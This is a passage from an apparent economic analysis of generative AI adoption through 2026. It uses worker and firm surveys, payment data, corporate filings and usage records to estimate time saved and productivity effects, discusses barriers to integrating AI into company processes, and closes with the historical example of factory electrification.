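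Use also varied widely around the average. In November 2024, 63% of those who used generative AI for work spent less than an hour on it on the days they used it, and 8% spent more than four hours. If users in each band averaged its midpoint and worked an eight-hour day, that 8% accounted for about a third of all the time spent with AI on those days. Time saved was less concentrated. A third of weekly users reported saving an hour or less, and a fifth reported saving four hours or more.

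### More users or deeper use

The same equation can separate growth in the number of users from growth in how much each uses AI, if all the numbers come from the same two quarters.

| | Q4 2024 | Q2 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers using AI weekly (u) | 26.4% | 39.2% | 48% |
| Share of a user's hours assisted (d) | 15.5% | 16.1% | 3% |
| Hours saved per assisted hour (r) | 0.34 | 0.34 | none |
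| Share of all hours saved (S) | 1.41% | 2.17% | 54% |

About nine-tenths of the growth in time saved came from additional users. The rest came from slightly more assisted hours per user, but this part is so small that rounding in the published figures could halve it or increase it by half. In a typical 40-hour week, the average user saved about 2.1 hours at the start and 2.2 at the end.

This calculation needs weekly use and hours assisted from the same quarter. Weekly use was 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024, before the series on hours began, and then dipped. Combining that figure with the first value for hours assisted would make use per worker appear to have grown by about 11%, three times the growth in the table. The dip may be mostly chance, since each round included only three to four thousand workers.

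Savings per user hardly changed over 18 months, which is surprising because the models improved a great deal. Newcomers may have pulled down the average by using AI less than people who started earlier. If everyone who used AI weekly in late 2024 still did so in mid-2026, and AI assisted the newcomers in 10% of their hours, then the share for earlier users must have risen from 15.5% to about 19%. The economists found some support for this explanation in their column for Equitable Growth, where people with at least six months' experience used AI for more of their work tasks. They expect use to deepen as workers gain experience. But each survey round uses a new sample, so nobody can check whether the same people went from 15.5% to 19%.

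The bands may also help explain the flat average. A third of those who used AI every workday in November 2024 were already in the top band for time saved, so their answers would be the same even if their savings had since doubled. The flat average is therefore good evidence that light users did not become heavy users in large numbers, but weak evidence about changes among the heaviest users.

### What the time saved would mean for output

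To convert time saved into a possible gain in output, Bick, Blandin and Deming use a standard model of the economy:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital such as buildings and machines, L is labour, and A covers everything else that affects their productivity. The exponent 1−α is labour's share of production costs. The model measures labour in hours, weighted by each worker's wage as a measure of productivity. If a worker saves two hours and spends them on more of the same work, the model counts two extra hours of labour. If A, K and the hours people actually work stay the same, output grows by roughly the percentage increase in labour times labour's share.

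In late 2024 workers saved 1.41% of their hours. Weighting by wages raises this to 2.1%, because AI users earn more than average. For example, suppose two people each work 40 hours. If one earns $60 an hour and saves two hours, while the other earns $20 and saves none, together they save 2.5% of their hours, or 3.75% when weighted by wages. The economists then multiply 2.1% by a labour share of 0.57, which the economist Daron Acemoglu had adjusted for the kinds of work exposed to AI. This gives a potential productivity gain of 1.2%. Acemoglu's own estimate was 0.7%, based on the tasks that AI might affect rather than on actual use.

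The model treats workers as interchangeable. If they are not, extra hours from AI users would be a poorer substitute for everyone else's work, and the gain would be smaller.

The 1.2% is a one-time increase in the level of output compared with an economy without generative AI, not an annual addition to growth. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* (2025) compares an earlier estimate of 1.1% with growth in American labour productivity, which was 1.6% in 2023 and 2.3% in 2024. The 1.1% built up over both years, so it should be compared with their combined growth of about 3.9%, not with growth in 2024 alone. AI could therefore explain at most a little over a quarter of the rise.

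If wages still affect the calculation in the same way, the 2.17% of hours saved in mid-2026 would imply that AI has raised the level of output by about 1.8%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than 18 months earlier, or about 0.4 points of extra growth a year. If time saved stayed at 2.17% of hours, output would stay 1.8% higher, but AI would no longer add to growth by this route. Time saved barely rose in the second quarter of 2026, but it had also dipped in the third quarter of 2025 before growing again, so one flat quarter is weak evidence that it has levelled off.

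### How far to trust the answers

All of these numbers rest on people's estimates of how their week would have gone without AI. Workers who like AI may overestimate how much it helps them, and those whose managers promote it may want to look like keen users. A staff note from the Federal Reserve (2026) compared this survey with two surveys of firms. According to TechInformed, the note listed social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, as one possible reason the results differed.

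Other surveys with similar questions get similar answers. In December 2024, the economists asked a separate online panel some of their questions. Of those who used generative AI for work, 39% spent at least an hour a day on it, compared with 37% in their own survey. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that a quarter of those who had used AI at work in the past week said it saved them less than an hour, and 31% said one to two hours. In Bick and colleagues' survey of November 2024, about 60% reported saving two hours or less, close to the Census Bureau's combined 56%. The agreement suggests that neither result is an accident of one panel, though people everywhere may overestimate their savings in the same way.

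The polling company Gallup asks employees how often they use AI in their role, from daily to never, but doesn't ask them to estimate hours. Its panel is a random sample, according to eMarketer's *Frequency of AI Use Among US Employees, Q2 2023-Q3 2025* (2025). In August 2025, 45% of employees used AI at least a few times a year, 23% at least a few times a week and 10% daily, according to The Decoder's *Nearly half of US workers now use AI on the job*. Daily use reached 12% that autumn, according to Fortune (2026). By February 2026, half of employees used AI and 28% used it at least a few times a week, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*.

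Gallup's total is about seven points higher than Bick and colleagues' in both the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, as expected, because Gallup asks about all AI and explicitly includes people who use it only a few times a year. Both totals grew at about the same pace between those quarters. Gallup's figures for frequent use are lower, however. Bick and colleagues found that 9% of workers already used generative AI every workday in November 2024, while Gallup found only 8% using any AI daily in the second quarter of 2025. If Gallup's figures are more accurate, the estimate of hours assisted is somewhat too high.

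Gallup's data also support the finding that use has broadened more than it has deepened. In 2023, 52% of employees who used AI at work did so at least a few times a week. In August 2025 the proportion was 51%, although the number of users had more than doubled. By February 2026 the proportion had risen to 56%, which may be the start of a shift toward heavier use.

Pew's surveys similarly found that the share of workers who did at least some of their work with AI rose from 16% in October 2024 to 21% in September 2025, but only 2% did all or most of it with AI in either year, according to The Spokesman-Review. Pew's 21% is far below the other surveys' totals, probably because someone who occasionally has a chatbot polish an email would not say they do some of their work with AI.

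Surveys differ on whether AI use at work is still growing. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) compares three. Two, one by Gallup and one by Bick and colleagues, show continued increases, while the third, by the economist Jonathan Hartley and colleagues, shows a recent fall. The lab does not explain the difference. Continued growth is more likely, since two of the three surveys found it and one of those used a large random sample.

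Direct measurements of time are much scarcer. The closest figure in the usage records is Epoch AI's 17 minutes a day in the ChatGPT app in November 2025. The survey's 6.4 assisted hours a week come to 77 minutes per workday, more than four times as much. But the app figure includes people without jobs and leaves out ChatGPT's website and every other AI product. Workers may also count time spent reading or editing an answer after closing the app. Still, a gap this large is a reason to suspect that the midpoints are too high.

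Randomised experiments measure the effect of AI by giving some people access to it and comparing their work with that of people without it. Bick and colleagues calculate that their survey implies a productivity gain of 30% for each hour spent using generative AI, close to the 27% average they cite from several such experiments. This agreement depends on using the midpoint for hours assisted. A figure nearer the lower bound would imply a gain several times as large. Experimenters also choose the task, whereas the survey covers whatever people used AI for that week. The experiments therefore make the reported savings plausible, but they don't show that anyone had two hours less work a week.

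### What happens to the saved time

The production model assumes that workers spend all their saved time on additional work. They may instead take a longer lunch or do the same tasks at an easier pace, especially if their employer doesn't know that they use AI. This on-the-job leisure makes workers better off without raising productivity. If workers put only half the saved time into more work, the implied productivity gain in late 2024 falls from 1.2% to 0.6%.

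Bick expects this leisure to be temporary. He told the St. Louis Fed that "sooner or later, firms will realize it" and demand more output from people who have the tools. There is some evidence that firms already get more output. In the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*, businesses in a region that includes Arkansas and most of Missouri reported that AI was helping them expand capacity and output with their existing staff. Most expected AI to cause little or no change in staffing over the next year. These reports are managers' impressions, and they do not show what share of the saved hours went into the extra output.

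Some of the time goes into checking what the AI produced. In principle the survey already subtracts this, because it compares the hours people worked with the hours they would have needed without AI. Suppose a report would take an analyst three hours to write without AI. With AI, she spends half an hour on the draft and an hour correcting it, so she saves an hour and a half. If she forgets about the corrections, she will report saving two and a half hours. If her supervisor corrects the draft instead, the analyst can truthfully report the larger saving, but the survey's estimate will miss the supervisor's hour, because only people who used AI themselves answer the question and none of the bands allows for a loss of time.

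The survey can also miss gains. Some people use AI to produce better work in the same number of hours, which counts as no time saved. And if a firm fully automates a task and lays off the people who did it, productivity may rise a good deal, but no worker is left to report hours assisted by AI.

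## From individual workers to company processes

A clerk can use AI for six hours a week without her employer changing any procedures or knowing about it. To learn what companies are doing, researchers have to survey them or examine their payments, public filings and software records. The results vary more than those from surveys of workers. Estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2026 range from about a fifth to nearly nine in ten.

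### What counts as a business that uses AI

Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, sets three prominent estimates side by side.

| Source | Who is covered | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses with employees | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 19.8% (spring 2026) |
| Ramp | US customers of a payments company | Paying for an AI product in a given month | 55.9% (September 2026) |
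| McKinsey | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | nearly 90% (May and June 2026) |

The Census Bureau's figure comes from its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the only one of the three that represents American businesses as a whole. The Bureau samples about 1.2 million nonfarm businesses with employees and divides them into six groups (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2026). It sends the questionnaire to a different group every two weeks, so each business receives it every 12 weeks for a year. The result mostly describes small firms, because every firm counts equally regardless of size and 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees.

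Ramp provides corporate cards and pays bills for its customers, so it can see what they buy. Its index covers more than 85,000 businesses, and one AI subscription on a company card is enough for a business to count as using AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that the index misses free tools and AI features inside other software. The data cover only Ramp's customers, although the post describes the result as the share of "all businesses".

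Those customers are probably keener on AI than the average firm. Ramp's figure is more than twice the Census Bureau's, even though it leaves out businesses that use only free tools, which the Bureau counts. Ramp's longer window, a month instead of two weeks, may explain some of the difference. Some managers may also forget about a subscription when they fill in the Census form.

McKinsey, a consulting firm, asks individuals about the organisation they work for. Over a third of its respondents work for organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion. In a company that large, some team in marketing or IT almost certainly uses AI regularly, so the nine-in-ten figure for regular use is less impressive than it seems. Only 37% of respondents credited AI with any positive effect on operating profit.

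Firm size also matters because some researchers weight their results by employment. Suppose one company with 910 employees uses AI and nine companies with 10 employees each do not. Then 10% of the companies use AI, but 91% of the employees work for a company that does. In the Census data from November 2025 to January 2026, Bonney and colleagues found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment.

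A Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives produced a much higher employment-weighted figure in November 2025, 78%. In the Federal Reserve staff note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) considers differences in sampling and weighting the most important reason for the gap between this survey and the Census Bureau's. But weighting raises the Census figure only from 18% to 32%, closing 14 of the 60 percentage points, so most of the gap must have other causes.

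Allen suggests several explanations for the difference between the survey results. Census respondents may leave out minor uses of AI because the Bureau originally wrote its questions to capture only significant ones. Executives may know more about their firms than whoever fills in the Census form, but they may also feel pressure to present AI as an efficiency measure. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, also surveyed executives, in four countries, and got a similarly high figure of 69% of firms. Allen recommends the Census survey for measuring the share of businesses that have adopted AI, and treats the Atlanta result as an upper bound on how many workers have access to it.

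### Two changes to the Census question

Until the autumn of 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions" instead, and the first result was 17.3%. Combining the two series produces a jump of about seven points within weeks, nearly all of it due to the change in the question.

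The change had the largest relative effect in industries that use AI mainly outside production. According to Allen, reported use rose by 159% in manufacturing but by 47% in professional services, where writing and analysis are the product. A furniture maker that used AI only for its advertisements could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

Survey wording had also distorted comparisons between countries. Surveys of workers found more AI use in the United States than in Europe, while surveys of firms found the reverse. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) traces the contradiction to the main European survey of firms, which already asked about uses such as marketing when the American survey did not.

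The second change came on October 19, 2026. Following an executive order by President Trump, the Bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", noting in brackets that this was formerly AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) quotes the successive versions of the question. Older versions gave techniques such as machine learning and voice recognition as examples, while the current one lists business uses such as marketing, pricing and customer service.

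This time there was no obvious jump. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the Census results, puts the national figure at 24.6% in the last survey with the old name and at 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. But an unfamiliar name could reduce yes answers while more concrete examples increase them, so the two effects may have cancelled out.

The share of businesses that say they do not know whether they use AI was 13.9% after the renaming, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), up from 10% to 11% in late 2025. Nobody has established that the new name caused the rise. Even if every business that didn't know was using AI, the total share using it would still be below 40%.

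The newest figures by firm size that avoid this problem go up to October 4, 2026. Willison averaged the six most recent surveys, which together include each of the Bureau's six groups of businesses once.

| Employees | Businesses using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Among the largest firms, the share was around 30% in February, so it rose by about ten points in eight months. These firms make up less than 1% of American businesses but employ 56% of workers, according to data Allen cites. Weighting each size group by its employment gives a rough overall figure of 34%. The true figure is probably higher, because the top group includes both firms with 250 employees and firms with 250,000, and very large firms in finance, information and professional services were already at 50% to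 60% the previous winter.

### How far AI reaches inside firms

A firm that answers yes to the Census question may have done anything from using AI for one advertisement to rebuilding a warehouse around it. The Bureau added more detailed questions between November 2025 and February 2026, and about 117,000 businesses answered them. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Distribution, production and sourcing were among the least common.

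Since 18% of firms used AI at all, these results imply that about 8% of American firms used it in four or more functions. Use by individual workers was similarly narrow. In 65% of firms where staff used generative AI, they used it for three or fewer kinds of task. The most common tasks were writing and editing, at 85%, and looking up information or technical help, at 50%.

Of the firms using AI, 66% used it only to augment tasks, which means it helped people with work they continued to do. About one in four used it to replace tasks that workers had done, according to *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, a slide presentation by a Census Bureau official (Jarmin, 2026). Of the firms that replaced tasks, 71% replaced only a small number. AI had therefore taken over more than a few tasks at about 7% of AI-using firms, or a little over 1% of all firms. Only 2% of firms reported that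 AI had reduced their employment.

The number of functions in which a firm uses AI is an imperfect measure of depth. If staff in the invoice office ask a chatbot for help with advertisements, job postings and spreadsheets, the office uses AI in three functions without rebuilding any process, whereas an office whose software reads, matches and pays invoices may use AI in only one. The augmentation figure has a similar weakness, because a firm can thoroughly reorganise a process around AI and still have people do every task in it.

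The response rate was only about 10%, and firms that ignore a government questionnaire may differ from those that answer it. One person also answers for the whole business, and in a company with thousands of employees, that person could easily overlook a department's experiment. But these problems are unlikely to hide widespread deep integration. The share of American firms using AI in four or more functions would have to be several times the survey's estimate to reach even a quarter.

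### What large companies tell investors

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) more directly measures the depth of AI adoption in the S&P 500, an index of large American corporations. Each company must file an annual report with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the law forbids materially false statements in it. The researchers extracted every paragraph containing an AI-related term from the reports from 2016 to 2025, then had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, score each company's paragraphs from 1 to 5.

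| Score | Meaning | Share of companies in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No sign that the company uses AI | 18% |
| 2 or 3 | Exploring AI, or using it in specific products or processes without stressing financial results | 61% |
| 4 | Full-scale use with expected savings or revenue | 10% |
| 5 | AI is central to strategy and embedded across the business | 11% |

The share of companies scoring 4 or 5 rose from 5% in 2022 to 21% in 2025. Among software and services companies, 70% got the top score. Banks were much more typical of the rest of the index. About 85% scored 3 and none scored 5, so nearly all had put AI into some product or process, but none described it as central to the business.

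Technology companies account for about two-thirds of those with deeply integrated AI. Yu and colleagues also apply the two-thirds share to all companies scoring 4 or 5, but their other numbers put it at a little under half. This wider group contains about 105 companies (21% of the whole index), of which about 47 are technology companies (62% of the 76 in the sector). Outside the technology sector, only about 4% of companies reached the top score.

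The researchers found that industries with high average scores also had high adoption in the Census survey (a correlation of 0.76) and in Ramp's index (0.87 in 2025). These correlations are good evidence that the method ranks industries correctly, but weaker evidence that a score of 5 marks deep integration, because neither the survey nor the index measures depth.

A company's products can also raise its score. Meta received a 5, and the passage the researchers reproduce is mostly about AI in its products, such as the systems that rank posts and recommend content. Meta's products depend on AI, so this is deep integration in one sense. But a software company could describe itself in much the same way even if its accountants and lawyers still worked as they did in 2020. The scores also cover every kind of machine learning, much of which is older than ChatGPT.

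The middle scores are also hard to tell apart. FedEx received a 4, which requires full-scale use, for a passage that is partly about testing autonomous vehicles and sorting robots. How much a company says about AI may also depend on whether investors ask. The threat of legal action discourages outright falsehoods, but companies can still choose how much to emphasize AI.

Deeply integrated companies were not clearly more productive, as measured by revenue per employee. Among technology companies, the average net profit margin was 14.4% at a score of 1, 12.4% at a score of 3 and 17.4% at a score of 5. Yu and colleagues call this a J-curve but make no claim about cause. The averages compare different companies, and those that were already profitable may have had more money to spend on AI.

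### Inside companies that pay for ChatGPT

ChatGPT Enterprise is a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to employers, who manage it centrally. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed usage records for organisations that adopted it between January 2024 and March 2026. Total output, measured in tokens, grew about sevenfold from June 2025 to March 2026.

Existing customers contributed about half of this growth. Among organisations that had adopted the product by June 2025, output rose nearly fourfold. If those organisations produced 100 units of text in June, they produced almost 400 in March, while all customers together produced 700. Existing customers therefore contributed about 300 of the 600 additional units.

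The fourfold increase may have causes other than deeper use. An organisation that gives accounts to four times as many employees will generate about four times as much text even if each person's habits stay the same. Longer answers also raise the total without anyone spending more time with AI. This could help to reconcile the records with Bick and colleagues' survey, in which the average user's share of assisted hours barely changed between late 2024 and mid-2026.

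How employees use AI also suggests that much of the activity is individual. In a sample of 973 organisations and 8.7 million messages, employees used ChatGPT most often for writing, communication and pulling information together six months after adoption. They also used it for many other tasks, from legal questions to data analysis, and no single workflow dominated. Early-career employees sent many more messages than senior ones. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that organisations are still learning how to build AI into their work, and that its long-run value depends on whether scattered individual use turns into an organisation-wide capability.

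Deep integration would be easiest to find where a company's own software connects directly to a model, as a bank's might for fraud checks, but the study excludes these connections. It also excludes personal accounts and all rival products. All five researchers are employees or paid contractors of OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in evidence of growing use.

OpenAI's customers also do not represent the whole market. Its share of Ramp's customers levelled off after most of 2025, while Anthropic's continued to grow. By August 2026, 43.8% of the businesses in the index were paying Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. A study of one supplier can therefore miss growth at others, or count a customer's switch from another supplier as new use.

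### Personal accounts and company adoption

With earlier technologies such as the mainframe computer, a firm had to buy the equipment before its employees could use it. Employees often start using generative AI before their firm adopts it. A clerk in the invoice office can open a free account at lunch and paste in a supplier's email that afternoon, months before her employer decides whether outside services may handle such data. She also has reasons to keep quiet about it, since her manager might forbid it, or notice that she now finishes early and give her more invoices.

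The most detailed evidence on how common this is comes from Germany. In *Low Barriers, High Stakes*, Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026) used a survey of nearly 10,000 employees from the second half of 2024 and found that 64% used AI tools at work, but only 20% did so frequently. Only about a third of users said their employer had introduced their most important tool. Surveys of German firms find that between a tenth and a quarter of establishments use AI.

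The remaining two-thirds of users include people whose employers knew about the tool and didn't mind, because the survey asked who had introduced it, not whether it was allowed. The survey also defined AI broadly, giving robots and image recognition among its examples, so the 64% is not comparable with American figures for generative AI. It was conducted in 2024, before many employers had bought licences.

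Employees whose employer had provided the tool used AI more often, received more training and reported larger productivity gains. They also faced more supervision by AI. But the researchers found that employer-led adoption did not increase the number of people using AI. Workers may have spread AI widely through casual use, and employers may then have deepened that use. Or employers may have bought tools mainly for the people who stood to gain most from them, in which case the purchase itself may have changed little.

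In the first years after ChatGPT's release, workers using AI without their employers' approval could plausibly explain the gap between surveys of workers and surveys of firms. Allen doubts that this explanation is still plausible in the United States. Executives report that firms employing 78% of the workforce use AI, so they must know about most of the use.

In the Census data, workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. At least 5% of all firms therefore had workers who used AI without the business having adopted it, which is more than a fifth of the firms where workers used it. The real share must be higher, because Bonney and colleagues also found firms where the business used AI but the workers did not. An online shop whose software sets prices automatically could be one example. Respondents could also report only the use they knew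 about.

So personal use does not always lead to company adoption, and companies can adopt AI without it. It is still unclear whether personal use makes adoption more likely. A single round of survey answers cannot show whether a firm with both kinds of use started with its staff or with its management. The Bureau surveys the same businesses several times a year, so it could check whether those where only individual workers use AI later adopt it as companies.

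The two kinds of use seem to have different consequences. In Bonney and colleagues' analysis, firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in their operations were more likely to report that AI had reduced employment. Use by workers was not significantly associated with such reports once the researchers controlled for these factors. These are correlations from a single period, and very few firms reported cuts. Still, the results fit the distinction between workers speeding up their own tasks and companies reorganising those tasks.

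### How fast companies are changing

Adoption by American businesses sped up during 2026. The Census figure rose by 2.5 percentage points in the 22 weeks to mid-April, from 17.3% to 19.8%, and by 4.8 points in the next 24 weeks. Proportional growth was slower than before, though. The share of businesses using AI to produce goods or services rose by 68% in the year to September 2025, while the broader measure rose by 42% in the 46 weeks to October 2026.

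Short-term changes in these data can mislead. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census figures that appeared to show AI use declining at large companies. Willison updated the chart a year later and found no lasting decline. For the same reason, Ramp's report of slower growth in August 2026 is weak evidence of a plateau. According to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, 44.8% of its customers were paying for AI in October 2025. That share rose by 11 points over the next 11 months.

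Firms also predict their own adoption fairly well. Around the turn of the year, they expected the Census figure to reach 22% within six months, and it was between 21.5% and 21.8% in late June and July. In late April they expected 23.0% in six months, and the figure was then about 25%, although the Bureau had changed its question by that time. A sudden wave of adoption would have produced much larger errors. So far, businesses seem to be adopting AI at roughly the pace they plan, or slightly faster.

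New small businesses start paying for AI sooner after opening than older ones did. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* reports that 10% of the 2025 cohort had paid for an AI service within six months, while the 2019 cohort took more than six years to reach the same share. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because ChatGPT didn't exist for most of the older firms' first four years, and both cohorts reached 10% around the same date. Still, adoption so soon after opening suggests that some new firms now treat AI as ordinary equipment.

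These figures all describe how quickly firms start using AI or paying for it. Much less is known about how quickly they integrate it. ChatGPT Enterprise output doubled about every three months, but that doesn't show that companies were rebuilding their processes at that rate. The best available data on depth are Yu and colleagues' scores, in which the share of large companies with AI in at least full-scale use rose from 5% to 21% in three years. The rise was slower outside the technology sector, though it was accelerating. The latest scores are for 2025, so they don't yet cover the months in which the Census Bureau recorded its fastest growth.

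## Why rebuilding work takes longer than opening an account

A clerk can open an AI account in a minute because nobody else has to change anything. To rebuild the way an office processes invoices, a company needs the cooperation of clerks, supervisors, software staff, lawyers and sometimes suppliers. Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026), in *Enterprise AI Playbook*, examined 51 company cases and found that some transformations took weeks and others took years, even with the same technology and the same uses. They attribute the difference entirely to the organisations, including their processes, leadership and willingness to change. Their comparison is good evidence that organisation matters, but it can't show how much a better AI model would have helped, because the companies had the same technology.

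### Six causes of delay

A company first has to find a use that is worth the trouble. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2021 survey, conducted with the Census Bureau, that asked American factory managers what had prevented or delayed their use of AI. The most common answer was cost (43%), followed by difficulty finding uses (28%). Chatbots like ChatGPT did not exist yet, so these managers were thinking of systems such as cameras that spot defects.

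An experiment with 515 fast-growing startups tested how much this search matters for generative AI. All received access to leading models, credits to use them and technical training, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* A randomly selected group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended general workshops on entrepreneurship. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) report that, compared with the others, the firms that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue.

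The gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, so the typical startup may not have come close to doubling its revenue. Suppose nine of ten startups earn $1,000 each, with or without the case studies, while the tenth earns $11,000 without them and $29,000 with them. Average revenue is 1.9 times as high with the case studies, though nine firms gained nothing. Startups also have few old procedures to protect. Still, both groups had the same tools, and a set of case studies costs little, so a lack of ideas held back at least some of these firms.

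Once a company has chosen a use for AI, it has to connect the AI to its data and software. In the invoice office, supplier records may be in one system and orders in another, while only the supervisor remembers which customers have special terms. McElheran and colleagues found unusually large losses from AI at a group of factories that were 60% less likely than average to be highly digitised, and suspect that poor data made the losses worse. Chatterji and colleagues found that adopters of ChatGPT Enterprise had already invested more in research and organisation than other public companies. Both comparisons fit the idea that AI is easier to add where the groundwork exists, though neither isolates the effect of data.

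The company also has to check what the AI produces. Suppose an AI system processes 100 invoices and gets 98 right. Unless it can flag the doubtful ones, someone must look at all 100 to find the two mistakes. If it gets 9,999 out of 10,000 right, the company can check a small sample and accept the occasional error, but it needs a long record of checked invoices before it can trust that accuracy rate. According to Yu and colleagues, how fast companies adopt AI depends on three things: accuracy, reorganisation and new risks. In software, where AI use is most advanced, *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) argues that checking has fallen behind the use of AI tools.

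Someone must also be liable for the mistakes that remain. If a clerk pays the wrong supplier, the office knows who made the error, but if an AI system does, the office, the company that sold the software or the developer of the model could be responsible. There is little direct evidence that unclear liability delays adoption. Only about 1% of the factory managers named uncertainty about regulation or industry standards as a barrier, but a camera that looks for defects raises fewer legal questions than a system that pays bills or advises patients. Yu and colleagues cite theoretical work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman on how fast a technology should be adopted, which may differ from how fast companies adopt it. In that work, gradual adoption is best when a technology could do serious harm, because everyone can learn from the first users' experience.

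Workers also need training. Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* cites a Boston Consulting Group survey in which only 36% of workers felt properly trained to use AI. Research reviewed in Henseke's *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found that when workers in Denmark in occupations well suited to AI did not use it, they most often cited a need for training. Henseke's own study, based on face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, found that people whose jobs suited AI were more likely to use it in countries with more workplace training. Those countries differ in other ways too, so training may explain only part of the pattern.

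Changing roles and incentives may be the hardest part. A clerk who automates invoice matching may be automating her own job, and a supervisor whose status depends on team size has little reason to help her. Henseke found that workers with more say in workplace decisions were more likely to use AI where their jobs suited it, which fits the idea that people cooperate more readily with changes they can influence.

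So far, AI has changed jobs only a little. Henseke found no clear effect of generative AI on the mix of tasks in European jobs, but most of the interviews took place in early 2024, when only 12% of workers used it for their job. In an experiment with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software, workers spent less time on email, but the number and mix of their tasks did not change. In Denmark, about 8% of workers who used chatbots reported entirely new tasks, and 17% did where their employer actively promoted AI. The promotion may have caused the difference, or employers may have promoted AI where jobs were already changing.

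### How slow steps limit a whole process

AI usually speeds up only some steps of a process. Let f be the share of the original time that these steps take, and k the number of times faster they become. If the whole process used to take one unit of time, the unassisted steps still take 1 − f, and the assisted steps now take f/k. The process as a whole therefore becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

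Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law. Suppose a company takes three days to enter and match an invoice's data, then seven days to approve and pay it. AI that makes the first part ten times faster cuts it from three days to 0.3. The whole process then takes 7.3 days instead of ten, so it is 1.37 times as fast.

| Share of time assisted (f) | Assisted steps twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
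|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

In the office where AI assists with 30% of the working time, replacing a very fast AI system with an instant one would barely help. Extending AI to more steps would help much more. If AI makes the assisted steps ten times faster, extending it from 30% to 60% of the time raises the overall speed-up from 1.37 times to 2.17 times, and extending it to 90% raises the speed-up to more than five times.

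The formula also applies to the survey of American workers by Bick and colleagues. In mid-2026, the average user worked with AI for 6.4 hours of a 40-hour week and saved 2.2 hours. Without AI, the same work would have taken 42.2 hours, including 8.6 hours for the AI-assisted tasks. So f is about 20% and k is 1.34, which gives an overall speed-up of about 5.5%. If AI had done those tasks instantly, the speed-up would still have been only about 26%. To gain more, workers would have to use AI for other parts of their work.

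If the office spends an extra day checking the AI's work, the invoice takes 8.3 days and the process is only 1.2 times as fast as before.

The office can pay invoices only as fast as its slowest step allows. If clerks can enter 120 invoices a day but the supervisor can approve only 100, the office pays 100 a day. Making the clerks ten times faster leaves the total at 100 and lengthens the supervisor's queue. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard uses this to explain why employees can report large gains while their company's results barely move. The office could move clerks to approvals or let software approve small invoices, but both require changing who has the authority to approve them.

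### How factories switched to electricity

The economist Paul David's 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer* is the standard account of why a useful technology can take decades to raise productivity. David compared computers with electric motors, which factories had long before they reorganised production around them.

In most nineteenth-century factories, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine turned long metal shafts below the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion from the shafts to each machine. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if another arrangement would have suited the work better. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were running, and if one broke, a whole room or even the entire factory could stop.

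Electric motors probably first drove factory machines in 1883. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In the 1890s, a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, ran 1,200 looms this way from one motor. The mill could draw power from a dam some distance upriver, but work on the factory floor hardly changed. An office that gives its clerks a chatbot but keeps its old procedures is in much the same position.

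Later, factories adopted group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for a group of machines, and then unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. The benefits of unit drive went well beyond saving energy. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains that owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved through the factory faster. They could also put up lighter, single-storey buildings, because the walls no longer had to support heavy shafts, and change one department without shutting down the others.

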